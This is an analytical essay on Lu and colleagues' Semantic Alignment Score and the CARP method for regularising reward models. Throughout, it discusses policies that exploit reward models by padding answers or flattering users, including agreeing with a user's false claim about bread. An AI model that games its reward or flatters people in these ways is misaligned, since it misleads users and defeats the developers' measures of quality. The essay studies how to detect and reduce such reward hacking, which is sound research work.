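The second premise is that the score responds to relevance and ignores artefacts. Lu and colleagues' Semantic Alignment Score, which measures the error in reconstructing a prompt's embedding from an answer, ignores artefacts fairly well. It favoured an original answer over a stylistic rewrite in 87.7% of cases. However, it did no better than chance at distinguishing the answers people chose from those they rejected.

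Lu and colleagues take the chance-level result as a sign that the score adds a signal separate from the preference labels. It also means that the score is almost useless for telling which of two ordinary answers is better. Any benefit would have to come from the kind of unusual answers that a policy finds under heavy optimisation and that preference datasets rarely contain.

Artefacts such as length are also related to the prompt. The right length for an answer to "What is the capital of Italy?" is too short for a question about the causes of the First World War. A score that ignored length would not detect when an answer was too long for its question.

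### Three meanings of "independent"

A semantic score is attractive as a check on the reward model because the two appear to be independent. Independence could mean that the semantic score was built without preference labels, that it comes from a different underlying model, or that the errors of the two scores are uncorrelated, which is the only one of the three that gives protection.

A score can be over-optimised even if it doesn't use preference labels. Stiennon and colleagues found that heavily optimising ROUGE, which scores summaries by word overlap, also made summaries worse.

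Using a different model is not enough either, because models can share errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a Google model and a Writer model with no publicly stated connection gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote among them was right on only 84.3%. The best single model was right on 90.5%. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs of confident errors shared between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, but from only 46 questions.

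The semantic score's errors may be more correlated with the reward model's if the two share a base model. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models slightly favour text written by their own base model or related models. A semantic score from the same family could share this bias. However, all of this evidence concerns language models and reward models. An embedding model does a different job, and its errors may well be less correlated with a reward model's. The argument depends on that correlation, which none of these studies measured.

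Its importance is easy to calculate. Suppose two scores each equal an answer's true quality plus an error that averages zero. Both errors have variance σ² and their correlation is ρ. The error of the average of the two scores has variance

(σ² + σ² + 2ρσ²) / 4 = σ²(1 + ρ)/2.

Averaging the two scores reduces the error variance from σ² to 0.5σ² when their errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), but only to 0.9σ² when ρ = 0.8. If quality also has variance σ² and everything is normally distributed, averaging raises the share of an apparent gain that is real from 50% to 67% when ρ = 0, but only to 53% when ρ = 0.8.

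The assumption of equal variances overstates the value of the semantic score. The score measures only relevance, so its error as a measure of quality includes everything else that makes an answer good. Suppose the standard deviation of its error is twice the reward model's. Even if the errors are uncorrelated, a plain average has an error variance of 1.25σ², which is worse than the reward model alone. The best mixture gives the semantic score a weight of 20% and has an error variance of 0.8σ². If the correlation reaches 0.5, the best weight is zero. A noisy semantic score can therefore help, but only if it has a small weight and its errors are only weakly correlated with the reward model's.

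### A toy case

The table gives invented scores for four answers to the question "Why does bread go stale faster in the fridge?" The direct answer explains that starch recrystallises faster in the cold. The padded answer gives the same explanation after a long introduction. The off-topic answer is a well-written guide to baking bread, and the last answer only repeats the question. The combined score is the reward plus k times the semantic score, where k sets the strength of the anchor.

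| Answer | True quality | Reward | Semantic score | Combined, k = 2 | Combined, k = 8 | Combined, k = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 3 | 2.0 | 0.80 | 3.6 | 8.4 | 11.6 |
| Padded | 2 | 2.6 | 0.70 | 4.0 | 8.2 | 11.0 |
| Off-topic | 0 | 2.3 | 0.20 | 2.7 | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| Repeats the question | 0 | 0.2 | 0.98 | 2.2 | 8.0 | 12.0 |

The reward model alone ranks the padded answer first and the baking guide second. A weak anchor, with k just above 0.5, is enough to put the guide below the direct answer. Padding is harder to correct, because the direct answer overtakes the padded one only when k exceeds 6. Even that depends on the introduction lowering the padded answer's semantic score from 0.80 to 0.70. If padding did not affect the score, both answers would score 0.80 and no value of k would rank the direct answer above the padded one.

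Above k = 10, the anchor creates a new mistake: the repeated question ranks first, because nothing is closer in meaning to a question than the question itself. Even at k = 8, the right answer ranks first only by a small margin. If the reference policy is equally likely to write each answer and β = 0.5, the optimal policy still writes the repeated question about half as often as the direct answer.

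Semantic scores are also likely to undervalue refusals. Lu and colleagues note that a safe refusal of a harmful request can seem off-topic compared with an answer that complies, and they switch off their anchor for pairs where the preferred answer scores much worse on alignment than the other.

Real reward models don't always overrate padding, either. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) scored several answers to a question about the capital of Italy, using a reward model that its authors had trained to give consistent scores as a text unfolds. "Rome" scored highest. "It is Rome", "Rome, also known as The Eternal City" and the wrong answer "Rome, GA" all scored lower. An anchor would have had nothing to correct here, and a strong one could have done harm, since an embedding may place "Rome" and "Rome, GA" close together.

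### Where the score can enter

Developers can introduce a semantic score at five points. In the table, a is a semantic score, where higher means a better fit to the prompt, and Δ is the preferred answer's value minus the rejected answer's.

| Entry point | Form |
|---|---|
| Offset in the reward model's loss | −log σ(Δr − k·Δa) |
| Ceiling on the reward margin | Δr has a limit that depends on how similar the two answers are |
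| Weight on each pair | −w · log σ(Δr), where w depends on the semantic score |
| Added term in the reward | the policy maximises r + k·a |
| Measure of the policy's drift | the policy maximises E[r] − β·D, where D is its distance in meaning from the reference policy |

The offset changes the reward margin needed to reach a given loss. If k = 2 and the preferred answer's semantic score is higher by 0.5, the margin must be 1 larger. Lu and colleagues show that the best-fitting reward is then the ordinary one plus k times the semantic score. In the ideal case, training with the offset therefore gives the same reward as training without it and adding k times the semantic score afterwards. In practice the two can differ, because the reward model must learn to approximate the semantic score from the text.

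This equivalence is a problem for the third premise. Adding k·a leaves the original reward intact, including any reward for length. If padding raises r by 0.6 and leaves a unchanged, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 favours the padded version by a factor of e⁶, about 400, with or without the anchor. The anchor only makes the artefact a smaller share of the total reward, which may change which answer best-of-N returns but does not remove the incentive to pad.

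Weighting the training pairs can reduce the incentive to write longer answers. Suppose the longer answer wins in 80 pairs and the shorter in 20, with no other difference between them. The fitted reward for being longer is log(80/20), or 1.39. If developers use the semantic score to halve the weight of the 80 pairs, the reward falls to log(40/20), or 0.69. This works only if the score reduces the weight of those pairs more than that of the other 20. A score unrelated to length would, on average, reduce both groups by the same proportion and leave the reward unchanged. A ceiling on the reward margin between similar answers avoids this problem, because a padded answer and its direct version mean nearly the same thing. However, it would also limit the margin between two similar answers when one of them is wrong.

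The simplest option is to add the semantic score to the reward as a separate term, since developers can do this with a finished reward model. But training then optimises the semantic score directly. Lamparth and colleagues added their length penalty to the reward in this way.

A semantic measure of drift leaves the reward unchanged and penalises the policy for giving answers that differ in meaning from the reference policy's. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) use a closely related penalty in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. They observed that answers which exploit the reward model tend to be outliers in its internal representation, and they penalise distance from the reference policy's answers in that representation. The reward model learns the representation from preference labels, so their measure isn't a semantic score, but one could use an ordinary embedding instead.

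### How this differs from a KL penalty and from an ensemble

A KL penalty also discourages drift, but it measures changes in probability regardless of their effect on meaning. Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to use either of two synonyms at ten places in an answer, and the trained policy always picks the same one. The trained policy has diverged by 6.9 nats, but the answer means the same. If the reference policy was equally likely to call a medicine "safe" or "unsafe", a policy that always writes "unsafe" diverges by only 0.69 nats. Miao and colleagues object that penalties at the level of individual tokens (words or pieces of words) restrict the policy too much. A semantic measure could in principle penalise the change to "unsafe" and ignore the choice of synonyms, although embeddings can also miss a reversal of meaning.

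The KL penalty has the advantage of using only the two policies' probabilities, so the policy has no learned measure of meaning to exploit. But it contains no information about which answers are good, which is consistent with Gao and colleagues' finding that it did no more than early stopping.

An ensemble averages several reward models, or combines them more cautiously, for instance by taking the lowest score. Miao and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which ensembles reduced reward hacking. Averaging removes errors that differ from one reward model to the next, such as those due to random starting values. It can't remove an error that all of them learned from the same labels. For n models with error variance σ² and correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is

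σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n,

which never falls below ρσ². With ρ = 0.8, five reward models leave 0.84σ². That is slightly worse than the 0.8σ² left by one reward model and a semantic score whose error is twice as large but uncorrelated. The case for the semantic score over a larger ensemble therefore rests almost entirely on the correlation being low.

### What search does to the argument

These variances describe ordinary answers, but optimisation favours unusual ones. In the earlier example, the reward model greatly overrates one answer in 1,000. If the semantic score overrates one in 100 and the errors are independent, both scores overrate one answer in 100,000, and best-of-N with 1,000 draws has about a 1% chance of finding one. If the answers that the semantic score overrates instead include every answer that the reward model overrates, the chance rises to 63%, the same as for the reward model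 alone. Reinforcement learning could raise it further by making these answers more common. Yet the correlation between the two errors across all answers is still only about 0.3, so a low correlation on an ordinary dataset is weak evidence for the fourth premise.

Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that three kinds of correction to a reward model can produce identical results on a fixed set of answers: one that works, one that shifts the policy towards another artefact, and one that goes too far. This holds even if the evaluators know the true reward of every answer. The researchers reviewed 30 published methods for reducing bias in preference learning and found none that reported the evidence needed to tell these outcomes apart. They recommend testing a correction with at least two reference policies, under best-of-N selection or policy training, and recording changes in length,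 confidence and flattery as well as correctness.

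## Measuring whether an answer fits its prompt: the Semantic Alignment Score

The Semantic Alignment Score (SAS) is based on the idea that a relevant answer reveals what the question was. For example, someone who reads only that starch recrystallises faster in the cold can guess that the question was about bread and fridges. A paragraph of compliments reveals much less, because it could follow almost any question. Lu and colleagues trained a small model, without preference labels, to predict a prompt's embedding from an answer. The score is the squared error of that prediction, so a lower score means a better fit.

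### Building the score

The training data are 20,000 prompts with four answers each. The prompts come from two published collections, Smoltalk (reasoning and code) and AlpacaFarm (everyday requests). Each prompt already had one answer, and Lu and colleagues generated three more with large models from the DeepSeek, LLaMA and Qwen families.

They then ran the texts through LLaMA-3-8B, an open language model that represents each token as a vector of 4,096 numbers and updates that vector layer by layer. The prompt's embedding is the vector at its last token in layer 14, near the middle of the network, where they expected information about meaning to be easiest to extract. (The paper doesn't say how it combines an answer's tokens into one vector.)

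The answer's vector then passes through a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes a vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder computes an activation for each feature. In the TopK version, which *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) traces to work by Makhzani and Frey in 2013, the encoder keeps only the K largest activations and sets the rest to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector as a sum of the K chosen features, weighted by their activations (*How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual*, 2025). Researchers mostly use sparse autoencoders to interpret language models, because the features tend to be easier to interpret than the raw numbers, as Bussmann, Leask and Nanda explain in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024).

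Lu and colleagues took a ready-made set, EleutherAI's *sae llama 3 8b 32x*, which EleutherAI trained on the RedPajama text corpus. The "32x" means 32 features for each of the 4,096 numbers, or 131,072 in all, and 192 of them stay active for any one answer. Lu and colleagues used only the encoder. In place of the decoder that rebuilds the answer's vector, they trained a linear one to predict the prompt's:

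SAS = |L·u + b − x|².

Here u is the answer's list of activations, x is the prompt's embedding, L is a matrix of weights and b is a constant vector. Training chooses L and b to minimise the average SAS over all 80,000 answers. Training took less than an hour on one graphics card. A decoder trained on cosine similarity did worse than one trained on squared error, and sparse features from layer 10 or 18 worked about as well as those from layer 14.

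In an invented example, the encoder has four features and keeps the two largest activations. The prompt asks why bread goes stale faster in the fridge, and its embedding is (3, 2). The decoder copies the "bread" activation into the first coordinate of its prediction and the "cold" activation into the second, and gives the other two features no weight.

| Answer | Bread | Cold | Enthusiasm | Lists | Prediction | SAS |
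|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | (3, 2) | 0 |
| With one compliment | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 | (3, 2) | 0 |
| Padded | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | (2.5, 2) | 0.25 |
| Effusive | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 0.1 | (3, 0) | 4 |
| Baking guide | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 | (3, 0) | 4 |

One compliment makes no difference because "enthusiasm" stays outside the top two. In the effusive answer, "enthusiasm" replaces "cold" in the top two, so the decoder can no longer identify fridges as the subject of the question, and the answer scores as badly as the off-topic guide.

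### Why style should cancel out

Four answers to one prompt share a subject but vary in style: one may open with a compliment and another may ramble. All four have the same target, so features that differ between them predict it poorly, and Lu and colleagues expect training to favour the features that the answers share.

To formalise this, they write the answer's embedding as the sum of its intent and artefact parts,

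y = f(w) + g(z),

where w is the prompt's intention and z stands for the artefacts. Their most important assumption is that the artefacts are independent of the prompt. They also assume that the artefacts' contribution averages zero and is rarely large, and that a gap of at least δ separates the weakest feature that the intent part would put in the top 192 from the strongest one it would leave out.

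A "flip" occurs when artefacts change which features make the top 192, as in the effusive answer. If they change every activation by less than δ/2, the weakest feature inside the group can't fall below the strongest one outside it, so no flip can occur. In the example, δ is 2.0 − 0.3 = 1.7, and the single compliment adds 0.8, just under half of that. Lu and colleagues show that

flip probability ≤ 2n · exp(−δ² / (8σ²)),

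where n is the number of features and σ is the typical size of the artefacts' effect on an activation. With 131,072 features, this guarantees a flip probability below 1% only if δ is about 12 times σ. So wide a gap seems unlikely between the 192nd and 193rd largest of so many activations. The formula is a worst case, though, and real flips could be much rarer than it allows.

Lu and colleagues state two theorems. The first compares the decoder fitted to real answers with an ideal one fitted to their intent parts alone. With enough answers, the difference between the two should be at most a constant times (ε + flip probability), where ε shrinks as the number of answers grows. Under the second theorem, the fitted decoder's prediction for a new answer should be close to the ideal decoder's prediction from that answer's intent part, which would make the score nearly independent of style.

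The second theorem is weaker than that description suggests, because its error bound contains a term proportional to σ that more data does not reduce. The padded answer in the table shows where this term comes from. If padding changes the activation of a feature that stays in the top group, that change directly affects the prediction.

The proof of the first theorem also has a gap. Fitting a linear decoder by least squares depends on two sets of averages, the products of each feature with the prompt's embedding and the products of the features with one another. Artefacts that average zero drop out of the first set. They don't drop out of the second, which includes squares, and squares can't cancel. Suppose there is one feature, its intent part and its artefact part both have variance 1, and the number to predict equals the intent part. The ideal weight is 1, but least squares gives

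1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5,

however many answers there are and even if no flip ever occurs. The paper covers this step with the word "similarly".

The shrinkage may help the method, since it gives less weight to features that vary a lot between answers to the same prompt. This effect is close to what Lu and colleagues want, but differs from what they claim to have proved. Their proof also requires inverting a matrix estimated from the data, which is possible only with at least as many answers as features, and they had 80,000 answers and 131,072 features. The case for the score therefore depends on how it performs in tests.

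### The test on 300 pairs

Lu and colleagues tested the decoder on 300 preference pairs, with 100 helpfulness pairs from HH-RLHF and 100 each from the maths and safety parts of *RewardBench 2*. GPT-4o-mini rewrote every chosen answer, making half longer and half more sycophantic, with instructions to keep the facts, stance and conclusions. The decoder is right about a rewrite if the original has a lower SAS than the rewrite. The last column of the table shows a separate test, in which the decoder is right if the chosen answer has a lower SAS than the rejected one. All figures are percentages.

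| Decoder | Rewrites: helpfulness | Rewrites: maths | Rewrites: safety | Rewrites: all | Chosen over rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 prompts, one answer each | 73 | 94 | 71 | 79.3 | 48.3 |
| 80,000 prompts, one answer each | 75 | 98 | 77 | 83.3 | 48.7 |
| 20,000 prompts, four answers each | 86 | 93 | 84 | 87.7 | 48.7 |
| Four answers each, no sparse autoencoder | 51 | 92 | 81 | 74.7 | 60.0 |

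The final decoder's 87.7% accuracy was measured on 300 pairs, so sampling error alone gives a range of about 84% to 91%. The figure is probably also slightly too high, because each decoder's reported accuracy comes from the epoch (pass through the training data) that scored best on these same pairs.

Four answers to each of 20,000 prompts worked better than one answer to each of 80,000, by 13 pairs out of 300. The theory doesn't predict this advantage, because the condition in the first theorem depends only on the total number of answers, which is the same in both cases. The variety of answer styles may explain it. If all the code answers in a training collection have the same layout, a decoder can use the layout to guess that the prompt was about code. Answers from three other models would weaken that link between layout and topic. Lu and colleagues didn't try 80,000 prompts with single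 answers spread across the same four sources, so their comparison can't separate the effect of repeating prompts from that of mixing styles.

The sparse autoencoder raised accuracy from 51% to 86% on helpfulness, but by only one point on maths and three on safety. A decoder that worked directly on the answer's embedding already detected padded mathematical solutions 92% of the time.

A score that ignored style would give an answer and its rewrite the same value, and would favour the original only about half the time. An accuracy of 87.7% shows that padding and flattery usually worsen the score, but the effect can be very small. In the paper's worked example, a plain answer to "Are tacos a Mexican food dish?" has an SAS of 0.7713. A gushing version, which opens with "Absolutely!" and calls tacos "a delightful dish", has an SAS of 0.7767, less than 1% higher. Accuracy records only which score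 is lower, so the test doesn't establish whether such differences are large enough to outweigh the extra reward a reward model gives the longer version.

It also cannot establish that padding and flattery caused the difference. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found that language models change more than they should when they rewrite a text. They asked GPT-4o to alter film reviews so that they no longer began with a vowel, and it also corrected the spelling. As a result, a reward model's score for one misspelt review rose from −7.6 to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6, which showed that the first letter had made no difference. Reber and colleagues therefore recommend comparing a rewrite with a rewrite of that rewrite, so that both texts carry the same side effects. Lu and colleagues later used these double rewrites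 on their reward models, but they tested the decoder on originals against single rewrites. Some of its 87.7% may therefore come from recognising text that GPT-4o-mini has rewritten.

They also checked whether SAS tracks answer length, and found a correlation of about 0.01 in magnitude between the score and the number of tokens. They report using 100 answers, too few to rule out a true correlation of up to about 0.2 in either direction. SAS could still penalise padding even if the correlation is near zero, because different questions call for answers of different lengths.

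### What the chance result means

The decoder gave the chosen answer a lower SAS than the rejected one in 48.7% of pairs. Allowing for sampling error, the range is about 43% to 54%, so the result is indistinguishable from chance. Lu and colleagues treat 50% as the target because they want a signal free of the labellers' biases.

Only a third of these labels are crowdworkers' choices between two helpful answers. A taste for long or flattering answers could bias those choices, so a score's independence from them would be a virtue. In the maths pairs, the chosen answer is correct and the rejected one is wrong, and the benchmark's developers checked every item by hand, so that kind of bias didn't affect the labels. The decoder's 47% on the maths pairs means that the score doesn't separate correct answers from wrong ones. The test on rewrites distinguishes SAS from a random number, which would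 be just as independent of the labels.

The decoder without the sparse autoencoder carried some information about which answer was better. It picked the chosen answer in 60% of all pairs and 65% of the safety pairs, rates unlikely to be due to chance. Lu and colleagues count the fall from 60% to 48.7% with the autoencoder as an improvement, but it is a loss for a developer who wants a second opinion on quality. However, the version without the autoencoder could not detect rewrites of helpful answers at all.

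Sparse autoencoder features can carry information about which answer people prefer, so the loss isn't inherent in sparse autoencoders. *SparseRM* (2025) describes a reward model built from the directions in those features that reflect preferences. Lu and colleagues trained their decoder only to predict the prompt, which it may do equally well from the better or the worse of two answers.

They also computed the score for 70,000 preference pairs they later used to train reward models. The chosen answers scored slightly lower on average than the rejected ones, but the two distributions almost coincided. Yet when they explain how the score should help in training, they assume that chosen answers usually capture the prompt's intention better. If that is true, either the score barely measures this difference or the difference is very small.

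### Hard cases

Lu and colleagues concede that the score may reward answers that are on topic but false, and they leave factual accuracy to the preference labels. One maths question in *RewardBench 2* is what kind of triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. The chosen answer is an acute scalene triangle, while some of the rejected answers say the triangle is obtuse because 80° is more than 90°. All the answers discuss triangles and types of angle, so any of them would help a decoder to guess the question, and the score gives little protection against such errors. Even the plain answer about tacos contains an error, that some people call them burritos, and the gushing version repeats it.

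They also concede that refusing a harmful request may score worse than complying. In the safety pairs, which compare refusals with compliant answers, the decoder ranked the chosen answer higher 46% of the time. With 100 pairs, this is again indistinguishable from chance, so the score did not strongly favour compliance.

One possible reason is that refusals often discuss the request. When a user in *RewardBench 2* asks for a guide to building a homemade tattoo gun, the chosen answer declines but mentions the gun and the risk of infection. A decoder could recover much of the question from that answer but very little from "I can't help with that", which fits thousands of requests. The score may therefore push a policy towards refusals that dwell on the harmful topic. Some refusals in the benchmark also don't deserve to be the chosen answer. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*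 (2026) lists six doubtful safety items, including one that favours refusing to write a script for an episode of *Game of Thrones* on copyright grounds.

Cosine similarity would give a perfect score to an answer that merely repeats the question. The SAS result is less certain, since the decoder learned from answers and may handle a question badly. But a repeated question should activate the features for its subject, with no padding to compete for the 192 places, so a low error seems likely. The same reasoning applies to an answer that restates the question at length before saying anything useful. Lu and colleagues don't discuss repeated questions or report a test on them, though a single test would show how SAS scores them.

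The paper also leaves out flattery that repeats the user's view, which is probably the most serious case. Suppose a user writes, "Bread obviously stays fresh longer in the fridge. How should I wrap it?" A flattering answer agrees that the fridge keeps bread fresh and recommends a plastic bag, while an honest one explains that bread goes stale faster in the fridge and suggests the freezer. The flattering answer repeats more of the prompt, so a decoder can probably reconstruct the prompt better from it, which would lower its SAS.

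This breaks the assumption that artefacts are independent of the prompt. What a flatterer agrees with depends on what the user has just claimed, so the artefact has an average, h(w), that varies with the prompt. The answer's embedding is then

y = [f(w) + h(w)] + [g(z) − h(w)],

and only the second bracket averages zero. The decoder has no means of separating h(w) from the real intent f(w), because both are predictable from the prompt. Extra answers don't help if the models that wrote them share a tendency to agree with the user, since the agreement is then common to all four.

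Real preference data contain this kind of flattery. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues found that the preferred answer was more often the one that agreed with the user's claims. The 300-pair test could not detect this problem because GPT-4o-mini was instructed to keep each answer's stance and add only stylistic material, such as compliments and polite openings.

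## Training a reward model with the Semantic Alignment Score

Lu and colleagues built the Semantic Alignment Score (SAS) to regularise reward models. Their method, CARP, keeps the usual preference labels and Bradley–Terry loss, and adds a term for how well each answer fits its prompt. The decoder that computes SAS stays fixed during this training, so it needs to score each pair only once, and the finished reward model runs without it.

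### The loss and its gradient

Let r_c and s_c be the reward and the SAS of the preferred answer, and r_r and s_r those of the rejected one. The loss is

loss = −log σ((r_c − r_r) + k(s_c − s_r)).

The constant k sets the strength of the regulariser, and k = 0 gives the ordinary loss. A lower SAS means a better fit, so the added term (the offset) is negative when the preferred answer fits the prompt better than the rejected one. The reward model then needs a larger margin to reach the same loss. When the preferred answer fits worse, the offset is positive and a smaller margin is enough.

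If z is the whole expression inside σ, the push towards a larger reward margin is

1 − σ(z).

In the previous section's invented example, the direct answer about stale bread had an SAS of 0 and the padded one 0.25. With k = 8, the offset for this pair is −2 or +2, depending on which answer the reader preferred. The table assumes that the reward model already favours the preferred answer by a margin of 1.

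| Case | Offset | z | Push on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss, either label | 0 | 1 | 0.27 |
| Reader preferred the direct answer | −2 | −1 | 0.73 |
| Reader preferred the padded answer | +2 | 3 | 0.047 |

A label that agrees with the score therefore has about 15 times as much influence here as one that conflicts with it. Lu and colleagues consider this right because, in their view, agreement suggests that the label is largely free of artefacts. A conflict may mean that an artefact misled the labeller, so they think training should move more slowly.

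That reasoning requires SAS to carry some information about which labels are wrong. But SAS scored the preferred answer higher no more often than chance, even on the maths pairs, where the labels are reliable. On such pairs, the loss would discount a correct label about as often as it would reinforce one.

A score that does no better than chance overall can still help if the labellers' mistakes are concentrated in pairs that it ranks well. Suppose 100 pairs differ only in padding, and labellers chose the padded answer in 60 of them. Ordinary training gives padding a reward of log(60/40), or 0.41. Suppose also that SAS scores the unpadded answer higher 87.7% of the time, as it did in the test on rewrites. Keeping only the pairs where the labeller chose the answer with the higher SAS would leave about 7 of the 60 and 35 of the 40, and the reward for padding would then be about −1.6. Few real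 pairs differ only in padding, so the effect in practice would be much weaker.

Such a filter also has a drawback. In every pair it keeps, the preferred answer has the lower SAS, so a reward model could fit those pairs perfectly by ranking answers by SAS, without learning anything else about quality.

### What the ideal optimum looks like

Lu and colleagues derive the effect of the extra term by a substitution, which they state as Proposition 1. Define

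f(x, y) = r(x, y) + k·SAS(x, y).

The loss then becomes −log σ(f_c − f_r), which is the ordinary loss with f in place of r. Whatever reward function minimises the ordinary loss must therefore also be the best choice of f. If we call that function r_ord, the best reward under the new loss is

r_new = r_ord − k·SAS.

Suppose r_ord is 2.0 for the direct answer about bread and 2.6 for the padded one. With k = 8, the new rewards are 2.0 and 0.6, so the direct answer now ranks first.

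The result holds only under ideal conditions. First, the reward model must be able to infer SAS from the text, even though the decoder uses the internal features of a LLaMA model and Lu and colleagues trained reward models from a different family, Google's Gemma. Second, the ordinary loss must have a minimum, which it lacks when a reward model can rank every training pair correctly. Third, the offset must apply to every pair, but Lu and colleagues switch it off for some.

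They also use the proposition to argue that the regulariser has a positive causal effect. The regulariser changes each answer's reward by −k·SAS, so it changes a preference pair's margin by −k(s_c − s_r). The average change is positive only if preferred answers have a lower SAS on average. In the training pairs their SAS is only slightly lower, which is expected because the score separates preferred from rejected answers no better than chance. The average effect may well be positive, then, but it is small compared with the spread. A positive average also doesn't establish that the reward model ranks answers more accurately.

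Given the proposition, an obvious control is to train an ordinary reward model, compute SAS separately and subtract k·SAS from the reward afterwards. A developer can then try many values of k in minutes without retraining. Lu and colleagues do not report comparing the new loss with this control. If the control worked as well, there would be no reason to change the training. Any advantage of the new loss would have to come from something outside the proposition, such as the reward model learning less from bad labels during a short training run.

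### How large the offset is

Lu and colleagues chose k = 64,000 for their larger reward model and 32,000 for the smaller one. They explain that k has to be large because the preferred and rejected answers have very similar scores.

The paper's figures allow a rough calculation of the offset. In its example about tacos, the plain answer and its gushing rewrite differ in SAS by 0.0054, which gives an offset of 346 when multiplied by 64,000. A pair counts as extreme in the paper when the preferred answer's SAS is more than 0.005 above the rejected one's, which corresponds to an offset above 320. About 7% of the training pairs are extreme. If the differences are roughly normal with a mean near zero, their standard deviation is about 0.0034, which corresponds to an offset of about 220.

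These offsets are in log-odds, the same units as reward margins, and a margin of 320 means odds of about 10¹³⁹ to 1. If the preferred answer's SAS were lower by just 0.0005, the offset would be −32, and the push would stay at almost exactly 1 for any realistic margin. If it were higher by 0.0005, the push would be about 10⁻¹⁴ and the pair would have practically no influence. The loss would therefore act as the strict filter described above, rather than just speeding up some updates and slowing down others. The push would also no longer fade once a pair has a comfortable margin.

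Proposition 1 would then describe the trained model poorly. With offsets in the hundreds, r_ord − k·SAS ranks answers almost entirely by SAS, so its accuracy on the 300 pairs from the decoder's test would be near 50%. The reward models that Lu and colleagues trained were much more accurate on a similar benchmark, so they would have to be far from the ideal optimum.

However, the printed scores may not be on the scale that the loss uses. SAS is a squared error over 4,096 coordinates, which a program can either sum or average. If the printed figures were sums and the loss used averages, k = 64,000 would act on the printed figures like a k of 15.6. A difference of 0.005 would then give an offset of 0.08, which barely changes the push. Lu and colleagues leave the scale unclear, so readers can't tell whether the method acts as a filter or only makes a slight adjustment.

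### Accuracy on RewardBench

Lu and colleagues trained reward models from two open Gemma-2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. Training made two passes over 70,000 preference pairs from a public collection of about 700,000. They compared CARP with an ordinary reward model and a rival method called RRM.

In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) try to remove artefacts by adding training pairs. For each prompt, they borrow the answers to two other prompts chosen at random. They label each of the prompt's own answers as better than any borrowed one, and any two borrowed answers as tied. This gives 14 extra pairs for each original pair. Tied answers may differ in length or use of bold type, so training the reward model to treat them as equal reduces any reward for these features alone. The method needs no semantic score, because the origin of each answer shows whether it belongs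 to the prompt.

The table gives accuracy on RewardBench in per cent. Its last column counts every pair equally.

| Reward model | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, ordinary | 97.77 | 54.82 | 83.24 | 66.18 | 72.46 |
| 2B, SAS | 96.93 | 58.99 | 79.05 | 71.56 | 74.54 |
| 2B, RRM | 96.37 | 57.24 | 68.92 | 79.52 | 75.51 |
| 9B, ordinary | 96.37 | 63.37 | 89.73 | 82.88 | 83.22 |
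| 9B, SAS | 94.69 | 68.86 | 88.24 | 89.87 | 86.83 |
| 9B, RRM | 97.21 | 67.98 | 80.95 | 91.40 | 85.93 |

With SAS, the 9-billion-parameter model ranked about 108 more of the 2,985 pairs correctly than the ordinary model. The gain on Chat-Hard fits the theory well, because many rejected answers in that category are attractive but don't follow the instruction.

Most of the overall gain, though, came from reasoning (maths and code), which makes up nearly half of the pairs and accounts for about 3.4 of the 3.6 points. The smaller model got worse on the other three categories combined. The reasoning gain is surprising, because SAS did no better than chance at separating correct maths answers from wrong ones. The correct and incorrect solutions may also differ in style, so a reward model that rewards padding less could pick more of the correct ones without being any better at checking them. Lu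 and colleagues don't test this.

They tried four values of k. The table shows accuracy over all pairs and on Safety.

| k | 2B, all pairs | 2B, Safety | 9B, all pairs | 9B, Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.46 | 83.24 | 83.22 | 89.73 |
| 4,000 | 71.73 | 81.62 | 83.04 | 89.59 |
| 16,000 | 73.30 | 79.73 | 85.63 | 89.32 |
| 32,000 | 74.54 | 79.05 | 86.20 | 89.50 |
| 64,000 | 74.70 | 77.43 | 86.83 | 88.24 |

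They chose k by its results on RewardBench and report the improvement on the same benchmark, so the reported figures are probably somewhat too high. This bias can't explain the whole gain in the 9-billion-parameter model, because k = 16,000 and k = 32,000 also gave clear improvements. It matters more for the 2-billion-parameter model, which gained only 2.1 points. For that model, they chose k = 32,000 over k = 64,000 because its unweighted average across the four categories was higher (76.63 against 76.48). They report one result for each setting, so it isn't clear how much the figures would vary between training runs.

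The sweep also suggests that the offsets were smaller than the printed scores imply. If the printed scores are on the scale that the loss uses, the typical offset at k = 4,000 is already about 14, enough to cancel the effect of most conflicting labels. We would then expect accuracy to change a lot between 0 and 4,000 and less after that. In the 9-billion-parameter model, however, accuracy hardly changed at 4,000 and rose most between 4,000 and 16,000.

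#### How fair the comparison with RRM is

RRM scored about one point higher than SAS with the smaller model and about one point lower with the larger. But the RRM that Lu and colleagues trained had the opposite effects on Safety and Reasoning from the original. Liu and colleagues found that RRM raised a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model's accuracy on Safety from 78.54% to 83.90% and lowered it on Reasoning from 94.58% to 90.62%. In Lu and colleagues' version, Safety fell from 89.73% to 80.95% and Reasoning rose from 82.88% to 91.40%.

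Liu and colleagues' reward model reads both answers together and outputs the probability that one is better, so a tie has a target of 50%. Lu and colleagues' reward model scores each answer separately, and the Bradley–Terry loss has no label for a tie, so for ties they substituted a squared penalty on the difference between the two rewards. Lu and colleagues also had a tenth as many preference pairs. Either difference could have altered the results, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better.

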